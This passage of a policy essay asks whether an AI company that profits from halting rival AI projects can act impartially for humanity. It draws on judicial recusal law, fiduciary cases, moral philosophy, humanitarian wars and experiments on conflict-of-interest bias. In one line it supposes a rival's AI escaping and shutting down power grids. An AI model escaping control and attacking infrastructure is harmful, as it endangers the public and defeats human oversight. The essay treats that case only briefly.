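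To use this rule, a developer would have to show that everyone else has a disqualifying interest too. Everyone has an interest in surviving, but very few people own shares in an AI company. In *Tumey*, the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the plea of necessity in one sentence, because other judges without the mayor's interest were available. Even if only the developer can carry out a halt, others may still be able to decide whether there should be one.

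Vermeule doubts that courts need the rule of necessity even for cases about judges' pay. If nobody impartial can hear a case, he suggests, perhaps nobody should. This argument is less persuasive when it comes to deciding whether to stop a lethal AI, because everyone may die if nobody decides, whereas the judges would only have been somewhat poorer if the courts had refused to hear the pay case.

Vermeule argues more broadly that the maxim is "a misleading half-truth". American legislators set their own pay, many draw the boundaries of their own districts, and government agencies write rules, bring cases under them and then judge those cases. Some of this is unavoidable, because whoever has final authority also rules on the limits of that authority. A developer could fairly say that governments would also be judging their own cause, since they would gain power by controlling AI. The developer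 would then have to show that its own interest was less dangerous.

Vermeule thinks that even where an impartial judge exists, insisting on one can sacrifice too much expertise, independence or motivation. Expertise is the developer's best argument. People with a stake in a subject have the most reason to learn about it, and AI companies know more than outsiders about what their models can do. But they know less about the rival models that a halt would be meant to stop. They can also give evidence without making the decision.

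The framers of the US Constitution let Congress set its own pay to protect its independence, since anyone else who controlled that pay, such as the states, might have used it to control Congress. They wanted several institutions strong enough to resist one another. This reasoning counts against a developer that halts all its rivals, because it would remove some of the strongest checks on itself.

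Self-interest can push people into useful work they would otherwise neglect, and a company with nothing to gain might never prepare for a halt. But private gain also encourages harmful acts, as the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse showed.

Vermeule would often replace disqualification with other safeguards. A president may pardon traitors, who might include his own accomplices, but Congress can still remove him from office. Such safeguards require someone strong enough to enforce them. Vermeule gives the example of small tennis tournaments, where referees are too expensive and players call their own lines. Players have a reason to be fair because their opponents can retaliate, but their calls become more selfish late in the match, when few chances to retaliate remain. A permanent halt would leave no later chance to retaliate.

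### "Nobody else can act in time"

A developer might accept all of this but reply that it has no time to find a better judge. Alexander Hamilton gave a similar reason for letting the president pardon rebels without waiting for Congress: "The loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal." Vermeule treats this as a sensible reason to tolerate a conflicted decision-maker. But Hamilton was writing about an act of mercy by an elected official whom Congress could remove.

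Courts have been wary of claims of urgency by people who stand to profit. The village in *Tumey* had labelled its scheme an emergency ordinance, but the U.S. Supreme Court still ruled against it. The Court also quoted an old English treatise by Hawkins, which says that even a magistrate who is assaulted on duty should ask another magistrate, if one is present, to help punish the offender.

The rule doesn't apply to self-defence, because a person fending off an attack isn't passing judgment on anyone. Locke, who wanted people to take their quarrels to a common judge, still allowed a victim to kill a robber who left no time to reach one. Modern law generally permits reasonable force against an imminent unlawful attack, in defence of oneself or others. A person who stands to profit from using such force keeps that right. For example, a woman attacked by her rich uncle may defend herself even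 if she is his heir, though she may not sit on the jury that decides whether she acted in self-defence.

If a rival's AI escaped and began shutting down power grids, a developer that disabled it would have a good claim to be defending others, even if its share price rose as a result. Stopping an unfinished training run is harder to justify, because the attack has not begun and may never come. Yudkowsky and others would reply that nobody would survive long enough to respond to a superintelligence's first attack. Some American states allow defensive force that is immediately necessary even if the attack is not yet imminent, which would help a developer that really had no later chance to prevent it.

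This reasoning supports stopping one dangerous project until somebody else can take over, but not keeping every rival stopped for years. That would be regulation, and it would leave plenty of time to ask a government or a court. Self-defence also assumes that a court can examine the act afterwards, so a company too powerful for any court to try would be judging its own case.

Developers would also have long foreseen the emergency. Yudkowsky estimates that five others would catch up in about two years, which leaves some time to prepare, though the first of them could catch up much sooner. Courts can issue emergency orders within a day, although they can't easily enforce them abroad. A company that expects to need a halt can ask governments now to name someone who could order one at short notice. If it never asks, it will be partly to blame when nobody else can act in time.

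## What impartiality asks of an agent for all humanity

When a judge is replaced for having a stake in a case, the new judge still has to decide how to weigh everyone's interests. Moral philosophers disagree about how to do that, and an AI developer's profit matters more on some of their views than on others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses a simple definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert. A person is impartial towards a group, in some respect, if it makes no difference to their actions which members gain or lose. A professor can be impartial among job applicants and still put her own children ahead of other people's. When a developer acts for humanity, the group is everyone, including its own shareholders. If the developer favours a halt that stops its rival but lets it keep selling, one way to apply the definition is to ask whether it would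 still favour the halt with the roles reversed.

### Equal weight for everyone's interests

Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi turned this idea into a calculation, in which someone with an equal chance of being any one of the *n* people a decision affects would choose whatever gives the highest average welfare, (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*.

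The developer's profit counts in this sum, but only for the welfare it brings to the people who receive it. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, so quadrupling anyone's wealth adds the same amount of welfare. The founder in the earlier illustration, whose stake rose from $20 billion to $80 billion, would then gain only as much as someone whose savings rose from $1,000 to $4,000. A halt that cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average.

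If everyone's interests get equal weight, a developer's profit hardly affects whether a halt is right, and a developer with a profit interest may carry one out. But a developer that takes this standard seriously must allow for its own bias in estimating the risk, and leave the decision to someone more reliable if anyone is available and there is time.

### Rules that everyone could accept

Other philosophers look for rules that everyone could accept. Cottingham (1998) notes in *Impartiality* that the Kantian tradition bases impartiality on fairness and equal respect, and tends to leave open how much partiality is acceptable.

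John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or position. Unlike Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being anyone, these people know no probabilities. Rawls thought they would protect whoever ended up worst off and accept economic inequalities only if these helped the worst off. He was writing about a single society, so applying his theory to a worldwide halt takes it beyond its original scope. Still, people who didn't know whether they would own the leading developer, work for its rival or live in a country with no AI industry would probably want some way to stop a lethal project. They would have little reason to let whoever stopped it keep the extra profits, unless nobody would stop it otherwise.

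T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) has a similar test, under which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time and does not add them up. One possible principle is that whoever first builds a safe AGI may stop everyone else's work and keep the profits. A rival's engineer would object to losing a job, but someone who would die if the work continued has a much stronger objection to allowing it. Customers would object to higher prices, and the owners have a poor answer to them, because the halt would save just as many lives without the price rise. The test therefore seems to count against the profit more than against the halt.

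Brian Barry's *Justice as Impartiality* (1995) distinguishes first-order impartiality, which means treating everyone alike in daily life, from second-order impartiality, which means living by rules that people with different aims could all accept. Barry thought justice required only the second, which lets parents favour their own children. Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, likewise allows people to favour friends and family with their own time and money, but not with what they hold in trust. He quotes Cottingham, who compares an official who gives jobs to favourites with someone who feeds their cat another person's cream. A developer may compete for customers on its shareholders' behalf, but if it claims to hold in trust for humanity the power to end other people's work, it may not use that power to favour its shareholders.

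Hooker also points out that a person can apply a rule fairly after choosing it for selfish reasons. Suppose a developer picked a safety test that only its own models could pass, then proposed to stop every company that had not passed it. The developer might apply this rule without favouritism, but its choice of rule would still be biased.

### Adam Smith's impartial spectator

Adam Smith wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we judge our own conduct by imagining how a well-informed onlooker with no stake in it would see it. In the race for wealth, he wrote, a man may run as hard as he can, but if he should "justle, or throw down" another runner, the spectators lose all sympathy for him. To extend his example, the spectators might forgive the man if the other runner had been about to kill the crowd, but they would want to know why he then ran on and collected the prize.

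Smith saw a weakness in relying on an imaginary spectator, because people see their own conduct least clearly when they are about to act and their passions are strongest. A developer's executives could easily imagine a spectator who agreed with them. Imagining a perfectly wise spectator doesn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who aren't wise themselves have no idea what such a spectator would choose. The executives would learn more by asking real outsiders.

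### The trustee's duty of loyalty

None of these theories disqualifies people simply because they would profit. The law is stricter with fiduciaries, such as trustees, solicitors and company directors, who have undertaken to act for someone else. Under the no-conflict rule, they must avoid situations in which their own interests may conflict with their duty. Under the no-profit rule, any profit they make from their role belongs to the person they serve. That person can waive either rule, but only with fully informed consent.

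The English case *Keech v. Sandford* (1726) shows how strict this is. A trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took a new lease for himself. The judge, Lord King, did not accuse him of fraud. He admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease", but ordered him to transfer it to the child and hand over the profits. He reasoned that if trustees could take such leases for themselves, few leases would ever be renewed for a child.

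In the House of Lords case *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), the agents had greatly helped their beneficiaries. A family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. The trust's solicitor, Tom Boardman, and one of its beneficiaries, Tom Phipps, decided that somebody needed to take control of the company. One trustee, an accountant, said he would not consider buying more shares "under any circumstances". Hicks explains in *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps* that the trust's terms also did not allow the purchase and it had no money for one.

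Boardman and Phipps therefore bought a majority of the shares with their own money and at their own risk, which the accountant was "only too glad" for them to do. The two men sold unprofitable parts of the business, making £47,000 for the trust and £75,000 for themselves. Phipps's brother John, who was entitled to five-eighteenths of the estate, then sued for the same fraction of their profit, or about £21,000. The Lords ruled for him by three votes to two, although nobody doubted the two men's honesty. They had used information and opportunities that came to them while they represented the trust, and did not have its informed consent to keep the profit. The courts still allowed them generous payment for their work.

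Critics have long thought this rule unfair. If Boardman had known he would lose his profit, he might have left the company alone, and the trust would have been £47,000 poorer. In *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), seven judges of the UK Supreme Court considered whether to relax the rule. Three men had taken over their firm's work of recovering a dead Georgian businessman's assets for his family, and had made $179 million. They argued that they should be able to keep whatever they could have earned without breaking their duties, for example by resigning sooner. The court refused to consider what might have happened. It would also refuse to consider an AI developer's claim that it would have beaten its rivals anyway.

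According to the lead judgment, the no-profit rule exists to keep fiduciaries away from temptation. It quotes a judge who wrote in 1874 that "the safety of mankind" required agents not to expose the people they serve to arguments of this sort. In 1972 another judge remarked that this might seem an exaggeration in the nuclear age. But the safety of mankind could literally depend on the rule if an agent were deciding whether to end the world's AI work.

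The three men kept 25% of their profit as an allowance for their work and skill. The same share of the founder's $60 billion gain would be $15 billion, still a very large interest in the outcome.

### How the agent gains

As a beneficiary, Tom Phipps was due about £13,000 of the trust's £47,000, and nobody objected to that. The dispute was over the shares he had bought for himself. An AI developer's founders would also gain both by surviving, as everyone would, and from their shares, which very few people own. If they gained only by surviving, they would pass every test described so far.

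Sidgwick and Harsanyi would accept an arrangement in which everyone gains but the agent gains more, if no other option did more good. Rawls would accept it if the agent's extra reward helped the worst off, perhaps by giving someone a reason to prepare for the job. Smith's spectator might not begrudge a reward for saving the world. But a trustee would have to hand over the extra profit, as Boardman did, even though the people he served were better off.

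An agent is hardest to defend when its gain depends on someone else's loss. If only rivals have to stop, some of the developer's profit comes from losses to people who are part of the humanity it claims to serve. Trustees must treat their beneficiaries even-handedly, and a trustee who enriched himself at the expense of some of them would break that duty as well as the no-profit rule.

Giving everyone's interests equal weight could still justify the halt if it saved enough lives, but not every loss would be necessary. Closing a dangerous project costs its investors money, but it doesn't require anyone's customers to pay more. Even if the developer in the earlier illustration paid out its whole $3 trillion gain, this might not make up for the losses, because monopoly prices usually cost customers more than they bring the seller.

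### Can anyone be humanity's fiduciary?

The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent argue that states are already agents for all humanity. William & Mary Law School's *Fiduciaries of Humanity* summarises their view that states hold their authority as trustees for their own citizens and for any foreigners subject to their power, and that international institutions have similar duties. Criddle used this theory to argue that Jordan, Lebanon and Turkey had to admit Syrian refugees who reached their borders, although none was a full party to the treaties that protect refugees.

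An agent can have these duties without being appointed. Fox-Decent and Criddle (2009), in *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights*, derive them from the irresistible power that states assume over people, and apply them to "statelike actors" too. A developer that could shut down every other AI project would arguably be such an actor. But Criddle and Fox-Decent also deny that anyone may dictate terms to their equals, and they object to arbitrary power even when its holder never abuses it. On their theory, the developer would probably have the duties of a ruler but no authority to rule, whether or not it made a profit.

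On one view, the test for a use of public power is whether someone could plausibly exercise it on behalf of everyone subject to it. Torture fails, because nobody can torture a person in that person's own name. A law requiring health warnings on cigarette packets passes, although it limits the seller's freedom of expression. A halt that applied to every AI company might also pass. A halt that let one company keep selling would be harder to defend, because that company would have to show how the exemption served its rivals' staff and customers.

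OpenAI explicitly claimed this role in its 2018 Charter, which states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The Charter also promises to "minimize conflicts of interest" among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. This is weaker than the no-conflict rule, because a company can minimise its conflicts and still have large ones. OpenAI's directors must also consider its shareholders.

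Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, doubts that a duty to a group as broad as humanity can bind anyone. Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue, and so could shareholders if the directors neglected the company's stated public benefit, but most of humanity could not. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, relied on the firmer duty that OpenAI's controlling nonprofit owed the public under charity law. After the restructuring went through in 2025, the campaign listed the Charter among the commitments that had survived.

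OpenAI's chief executive has since described the company's role more modestly. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) does not mention a fiduciary duty and writes that key decisions about AI should be democratic and "not just made by AI labs". If OpenAI still believes this, it can recommend a halt but should not impose one on its own.

### Who could consent for humanity?

An AI developer can owe humanity special loyalty even though humanity never appointed it. Nobody had hired Boardman and Phipps to buy shares, but they owed the trust their loyalty partly because they had presented themselves as its representatives. Boardman had told the company's chairman that he was acting for the trust. A developer that says it is acting for humanity presents itself in much the same way. If it stopped saying so, it would be a private company attacking its competitors.

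A better objection is that the rules are impossible to satisfy, because nobody can waive them on humanity's behalf. According to the Court of Appeal's *Boulting v Association of Cinematograph, Television and Allied Technicians* (1963), consent requires people to fully understand what they are doing, what their legal rights are and that they are giving up some of those rights. Customers who click to accept a chatbot's terms of service have not consented in this sense, and people not yet born can't.

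The courts have not relaxed the rules for people who cannot consent. The beneficiary in *Keech* was a child, and one of the trustees in *Boardman* was over 80 and senile. But someone else can sometimes consent for them. English courts can approve changes to a trust on behalf of children and people not yet born, and attorneys general look after the public's interest in charities. No court or official can do this for the whole world. Agreement among many governments would come closest, though some would have their own reasons to want or oppose a halt.

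Until somebody can give that consent, a developer that wants to meet a trustee's standard has to give up the profit or leave the decision to others. It would have to do so beforehand. Courts usually deal with a disloyal trustee afterwards, by cancelling a sale or recovering the money. They might recover the developer's profits from a permanent halt, but they could not give its rivals back their lost years of work.

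## Whether selfish motives spoil a good result

The law makes a trustee hand over the profit even when the beneficiaries are better off. This rule can seem petty when the benefit is survival. Suppose a company prevents human extinction by halting its rivals' AI work, and the founder in the earlier illustration gains $60 billion. Most people would presumably think this a good bargain.

### The case that motive doesn't matter

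Mill held in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that anyone who saves a person from drowning does the right thing, whether they act out of duty or in the hope of a reward. He thought the motive affects only what we should think of the rescuer.

A clergyman objected with the case of a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill answered that this is a different act from an ordinary rescue, because it is only the first step towards the torture. He distinguished a person's intention, what they set out to do, from their motive, the feeling that makes them want to do it, and held that only the intention bears on whether the act is right. By this standard, a company that stopped a lethal project partly for the money would do nothing wrong by wanting the money. But if it planned from the start to keep its rivals closed so that it could raise prices, the price rises would be part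 of its intention.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that people deciding what to do should look at the world rather than at their own intentions. *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (McMahan, 2009) discusses her example of a wartime pilot who asks whether he may bomb a military site, knowing that the explosion will also kill children nearby. Thomson thought it would be absurd to answer that he may if he is aiming at the site but not if he is aiming at the children, since the same people would die either way. In another of her examples, Alfred wants to hasten his sick wife's death and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may certainly give it to her.

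Scanlon agrees with Thomson. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he explains that many people don't because they confuse whether someone may do a thing with whether that person decided well. In *Intention and Permissibility*, he describes the distinction as one between using a principle beforehand to guide action and using it afterwards to appraise the person who acted.

Scanlon imagines a woman who saves a man she hates only because his death would leave her political opponent a fortune to spend on campaigning. She can't choose what she sees as a reason, so she can either save him for this reason or let him die. Similarly, a founder who cared only about money could either stop a lethal project for financial reasons or let it continue, and everyone else would want the founder to stop it.

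Scanlon makes some exceptions. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, describes one in which a person pretends to care about a rich relative's health in the hope of an inheritance. This is wrong because it misleads the relative. A company that claimed to act only for humanity, when it mainly wanted the money, would likewise wrong the people who believed it, even if the halt was justified.

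### Kant, double effect and right intention

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a shopkeeper who never overcharges inexperienced customers, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant thought this conduct had no moral worth, but he didn't think it was wrong, and the customers still paid a fair price. On this view, a company that saved the world for money would deserve no moral credit, but that doesn't mean it should have held back.

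The doctrine of double effect poses a more serious challenge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, causing a harm as a side effect of doing good is sometimes permissible even when causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. A pilot who aims at a military site may be justified even if children die as a side effect, while a pilot who aims at the children is not.

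Under the doctrine, a company may shut down a lethal project and accept the losses to the project's investors as a side effect. If the company instead aimed to bankrupt a competitor and take its customers, the same computers would be shut down, but the investors' losses would be the company's means of getting rich, and humanity's survival would be the side effect.

McMahan defends the view that a bad intention can make an act wrong, while noting that most moral philosophers now probably reject double effect. But McMahan doesn't require good motives, only that people not act for wrongful reasons. Someone who avoids stealing only out of fear of prison has an unimpressive reason but not a wrongful one. Wanting to make money isn't wrongful in itself either, so this view would condemn a company that set out to ruin innocent people, but not a company merely for hoping to profit.

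McMahan also imagines a commander who has correctly judged that a raid is justified and must choose between two pilots. One means well but would probably miss. The other is highly skilled but would fly the mission in order to kill the children. McMahan thinks the commander may send the skilled pilot, even though that pilot would be acting wrongly. So other people may have good reason to want an act done even if the person doing it acts wrongly. But the pilot doesn't have to judge whether the raid is justified, because the commander has already done so. A company that halted its rivals on its own authority would have to both make that judgment and act on it.

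Thomas Aquinas held that a wicked intent can make a war unlawful even when its cause is just. Just war theorists still usually list right intention as a condition, although *A Critique of the Right Intention Condition* (2016) argues for dropping it. Wars that stop massacres are a good test of the condition, because states rarely if ever fight them only to save lives.

### Three wars that stopped mass killing

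In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) looked for a clear case of humanitarian intervention, meaning a war to rescue another country's people from atrocities. He found only cases where the humane motive was one among several. He concluded that a mixed motive is "a reason to be skeptical" and to examine the other motives closely, but not necessarily an argument against intervening.

His best example is India's 1971 invasion of East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Pakistan's army had responded to a movement for autonomy with massacres, and its officers carried lists of political and intellectual leaders to kill. India took in 10 million refugees, according to *India's Role in Bangladesh's War of Independence*. India also helped Bengali guerrillas, and in December it defeated the Pakistani army in two weeks.

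India also weakened an old enemy. But all its motives led it to do what the Bengalis wanted, and it left soon afterwards without taking control of the new state. Walzer concluded that circumstances sometimes lead self-interested actors to do good.

Walzer contrasts this with the American war against Spain in Cuba in 1898. Spain had forced country people into fortified towns, where thousands died. The Americans ended that policy, but they refused to recognise the Cuban rebels' government, occupied the island for three years and then restricted its independence. Despite the humane result, he does not count the war as a humanitarian intervention, because an intervener may not block what the victims were trying to achieve.

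Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in December 1978 is harder to judge. The Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed more than a million Cambodians, had also been raiding Vietnamese villages. Vietnam overthrew them in about two weeks, installed a friendly government and kept troops in the country until 1989. In *The Politics of Rescue* (1995), Walzer lists the invasion as justified, but adds that the Vietnamese stayed "for reasons of their own".

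Tesón, in *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005), doubts that Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia was a humanitarian intervention. Like Mill, he separates intention from motive. He thinks an intervener must at least intend to free the victims, but Vietnam imposed a harsh dictatorship of its own. Nardin, in *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect*, is more lenient, arguing that stopping a slaughter is right even for governments that are not entirely blameless.

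A long stay doesn't prove selfishness, though. The Khmer Rouge went on fighting from bases near the Thai border and might have returned to power if Vietnam had left at once. Walzer came to think that rescuers sometimes have to stay, because the killing may resume when they leave. A company that kept its rivals shut down for years could likewise argue that work on dangerous AI would resume if they reopened, and it might be right.

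Tanzania's war with Uganda began as self-defence. The Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, whose regime had killed at least tens of thousands of people, sent troops to seize a strip of Tanzanian land in October 1978. Tanzania drove them out, marched on to the Ugandan capital and overthrew Amin the following April. In *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness*, Jeangène Vilmer (2007) cites this war and Vietnam's as evidence that a state acting for its own security can still bring about a humane result. But Milton Obote, an ally of Tanzania's president, regained power in a disputed election in 1980, and many thousands of civilians died in the civil war that followed.

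Jeangène Vilmer would drop the requirement that interveners be disinterested, because states never are and outsiders can't measure which of a government's motives came first. He asks instead whether the intervener's interests contradict those of the people it is supposed to save. An AI company would pass this test on preventing extinction, because its owners want to live too. But its interests may well conflict with humanity's on prices, on how long the halt should last and on whether anyone else should be allowed to build a safe AI.

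Tesón thinks a rescue can be justified even if the rescuer isn't entitled to profit from it. If someone overthrows a tyrant and sets up a democracy as part of a plan to steal the tyrant's wealth, the liberation is justified in his view, but other people may still punish the liberator and return the wealth to its owners. Similarly, one could approve of a halt and still take away the company's extra profits, but only if somebody is strong enough to take them.

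### Three ways a selfish motive could count

A selfish motive could count against an act for any of these reasons:

- It makes the act wrong.
- It is evidence that the judgment behind the act is unreliable.
- It helps predict what the actor will do afterwards with its power.

The wars make the first claim hard to believe in its general form. If India had invaded only to weaken Pakistan but had done the same things, the Bengalis would have had just as much reason to welcome its army. People who accept double effect can still object to a company that aims at its rivals' ruin, but an ordinary wish for profit doesn't seem to make a rescue wrong.

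Doubts about the company's judgment don't depend on that claim. Mill's rescuer can see someone drowning, and India could see millions of refugees, whose accounts did not depend on what Indian generals stood to gain. An AI company, by contrast, would be acting on a forecast that a rival's system was going to kill everyone. Thomson would tell the company to look at the facts, but the public would have to rely on the company's account of them. Experiments suggest that money can bias people's judgment without their noticing.

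A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one in ten advanced AI projects is lethal. An impartial evaluator raises the alarm about 90% of lethal projects and 10% of harmless ones. If that evaluator calls a project lethal, the chance that it really is lethal is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Now suppose that a company which would profit from closing the project raises the alarm about 95% of lethal projects and 40% of harmless ones. The chance that its alarm is correct is

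(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 21%.

The company misses fewer lethal projects than the evaluator does, and it may sincerely believe every alarm it raises. But nearly four in five of its alarms are false. Its profit interest makes its alarms less informative to everyone else, even though it doesn't make any particular alarm wrong, so other people should want a second opinion.

The philosopher Holton connects double effect with the problem that judgment can fail in the heat of the moment. After a terrorist attack, for instance, people may talk themselves into torture that they would have rejected when calmer. He suggests that moral resolutions made beforehand help people resist. An AI company could publish in advance what evidence it would need before it tried to stop anyone. This would help against panic, but less against a profit interest, since the company could already expect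 the profit when it decided what evidence to require.

Even some philosophers who think a motive can't make an act wrong accept that it can help predict what someone will do. Mill wrote that a motive matters especially when it shows "a bent of character" from which useful or harmful actions are likely to follow. Scanlon accepts that an agent's intentions can bear on whether an act is permissible when they affect its likely consequences. Someone who rescues a swimmer for a reward will probably take the money and go home, but a company that halts its rivals for profit has to keep them halted to go on earning it.

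India's interests gave it a reason to leave Bangladesh because, according to Walzer, leaving let it avoid responsibility for a desperately poor and politically unstable country. The company in the earlier illustration would instead have a reason to prolong the halt, since each year of it would bring in an extra $300 billion. If researchers later found a way for its rivals to work safely, the company would lose that income by admitting it. It would also control much of the evidence about whether the danger had passed.

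### Judging before and after the outcome

The original objection begins "if halting rivals saves everyone", which assumes that the outcome is known. McMahan distinguishes what is permissible given a person's beliefs, given the available evidence, and given the facts. People can judge a halt by the facts in hindsight, but anyone who has to authorise it beforehand has only the evidence, so the source of that evidence matters a great deal.

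A surgeon who earns a fee for every operation may save a patient's life, and the patient would be foolish to resent the fee. The hospital can still reasonably require a second opinion before the next operation, because its rule must cover every case in which the surgeon recommends surgery, including those where the patient doesn't need it. A government deciding whether AI companies may halt their rivals would be in the same position as the hospital.

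Jeangène Vilmer points out that an assessment of a war is most useful, but also least reliable, before the war starts. For example, in a 2005 essay Tesón defended the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a humanitarian intervention, citing an election in which eight million Iraqis had voted. He conceded that the justification depended partly on success, which people could know only afterwards. Within about a year, Iraq was in a sectarian civil war that killed tens of thousands of people.

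A successful halt might be impossible to judge even afterwards. India, Vietnam and Tanzania overthrew or defeated forces that had already killed many people, whereas a company that stopped a rival's training run would be preventing deaths that had not begun. In *The Politics of Rescue*, Walzer makes a similar point about Rwanda, where an early intervention might have prevented an exodus of refugees, but "no one would know what hadn't happened". If humanity were still alive ten years after a halt, the company would say the halt had worked, and its former rivals would say their AI had been safe all along. The halt would have destroyed the best means of finding out who was right.

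## Evidence that money biases judgment

The earlier example, in which a profit interest quadrupled a company's false alarms, used invented figures. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers have measured how money affects judgment in other settings, from students guessing the value of coins in a jar to thousands of drug trials. Judgments usually favour whoever stands to gain, but the bias is often modest, and money isn't always the main cause.

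### Bargainers and auditors

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed experiments they had run with colleagues. In the first, 160 students played the plaintiff or the defendant in a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both sides read the same testimony. Before bargaining for real money, each student privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy. On average, the plaintiffs guessed about $14,500 more than the defendants.

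Knowing their role changed how the students read the evidence. In a later experiment, 6% of pairs failed to settle when students learned their roles only after reading the testimony, compared with 28% when they knew from the start. Warning students about the bias didn't help, apparently because they expected to find it only in their opponents. But when the researchers asked students to list the weaknesses in their own case, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

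Babcock and Loewenstein found the same bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side named nearby districts as fair comparisons for teachers' pay, and the unions tended to name better-paying ones. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had people bargain under the threat of a strike. The more each side's idea of a fair deal favoured itself, the longer the strikes lasted, which cost both sides money.

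Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company whose accounts they were checking had hired them, and half read that an outside investor had. The first group approved the accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The auditors had nothing to gain from either answer, so imagining a client was enough to sway some of them, though both groups rejected most of the accounts.

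In a second experiment, 56 people acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. After advising their clients, they gave the experimenters a private valuation. They earned a bonus if it came close to the value that eight accounting and finance professors had agreed on, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Since they were paid for accuracy, they presumably believed their own figures. They knew their role might have influenced them, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

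Some of these agents received a fixed fee, while others earned more if their client got a better price. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in bias between them. In a third experiment every agent received a fixed fee, and their private valuations still favoured their clients. Taking a side seems to have mattered more than the money, which suggests that removing a company's profit might not make it impartial. But the payments were only a few dollars, and an experiment with 56 agents and three pay schemes could easily have missed a real effect of pay.

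Professionals may drift into this kind of partiality over years. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process moral seduction in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and use it to explain why people often don't realise how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

### Advisers who admit their conflict

A common remedy is to make people disclose their interests, so that listeners can allow for them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make matters worse. They had 147 students play a game with jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more if the estimator was accurate, while others earned more if the estimator guessed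 too high. Some of the estimators whose advisers gained from high guesses received a note, in large bold type, explaining how the adviser made money.

Cain's dissertation gives the averages for six jars, whose true value averaged $18.16:

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
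| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but by less than $2.50. Their average guess in the last column was almost exactly right, but only because the exaggeration offset a general tendency to guess low. Their individual guesses were further off than those in the other two groups, and they earned the least.

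Unlike the agents who valued a company, these advisers mostly gave advice that was less accurate than their private estimates. Those estimates differed little between the three groups, and not to a statistically significant degree. So money seems to work in at least two ways, by changing what people believe and by changing what they are willing to tell others. Either effect might influence an AI company's leaders when they describe a rival as dangerous.

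In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest backfires. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or they may feel that a fair warning gives them moral licence to mislead. When Sah repeated the paper's main study, advisers who had to disclose a conflict again gave more biased recommendations about house prices, but Sah found little or no sign of an effect on the people they advised.

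Whether disclosure helps depends on the setting. Sah's *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019) found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers think the norm is to put clients first, and increases it when they think the norm is to look after themselves. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which studied advisers with reputations to protect, concludes that disclosure rules may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. A company that had halted all its rivals would face no such competition.

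Disclosure can also work by discouraging people from taking on a conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, asked advisers to help a partner estimate how many dots in a large grid were filled in. The partners could see only a small corner of the grid. In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, the advisers could not avoid an incentive to exaggerate. Disclosure backfired as before, and advisers overstated the number by an average of 92 dots when they had to disclose the incentive and 29 when they didn't.

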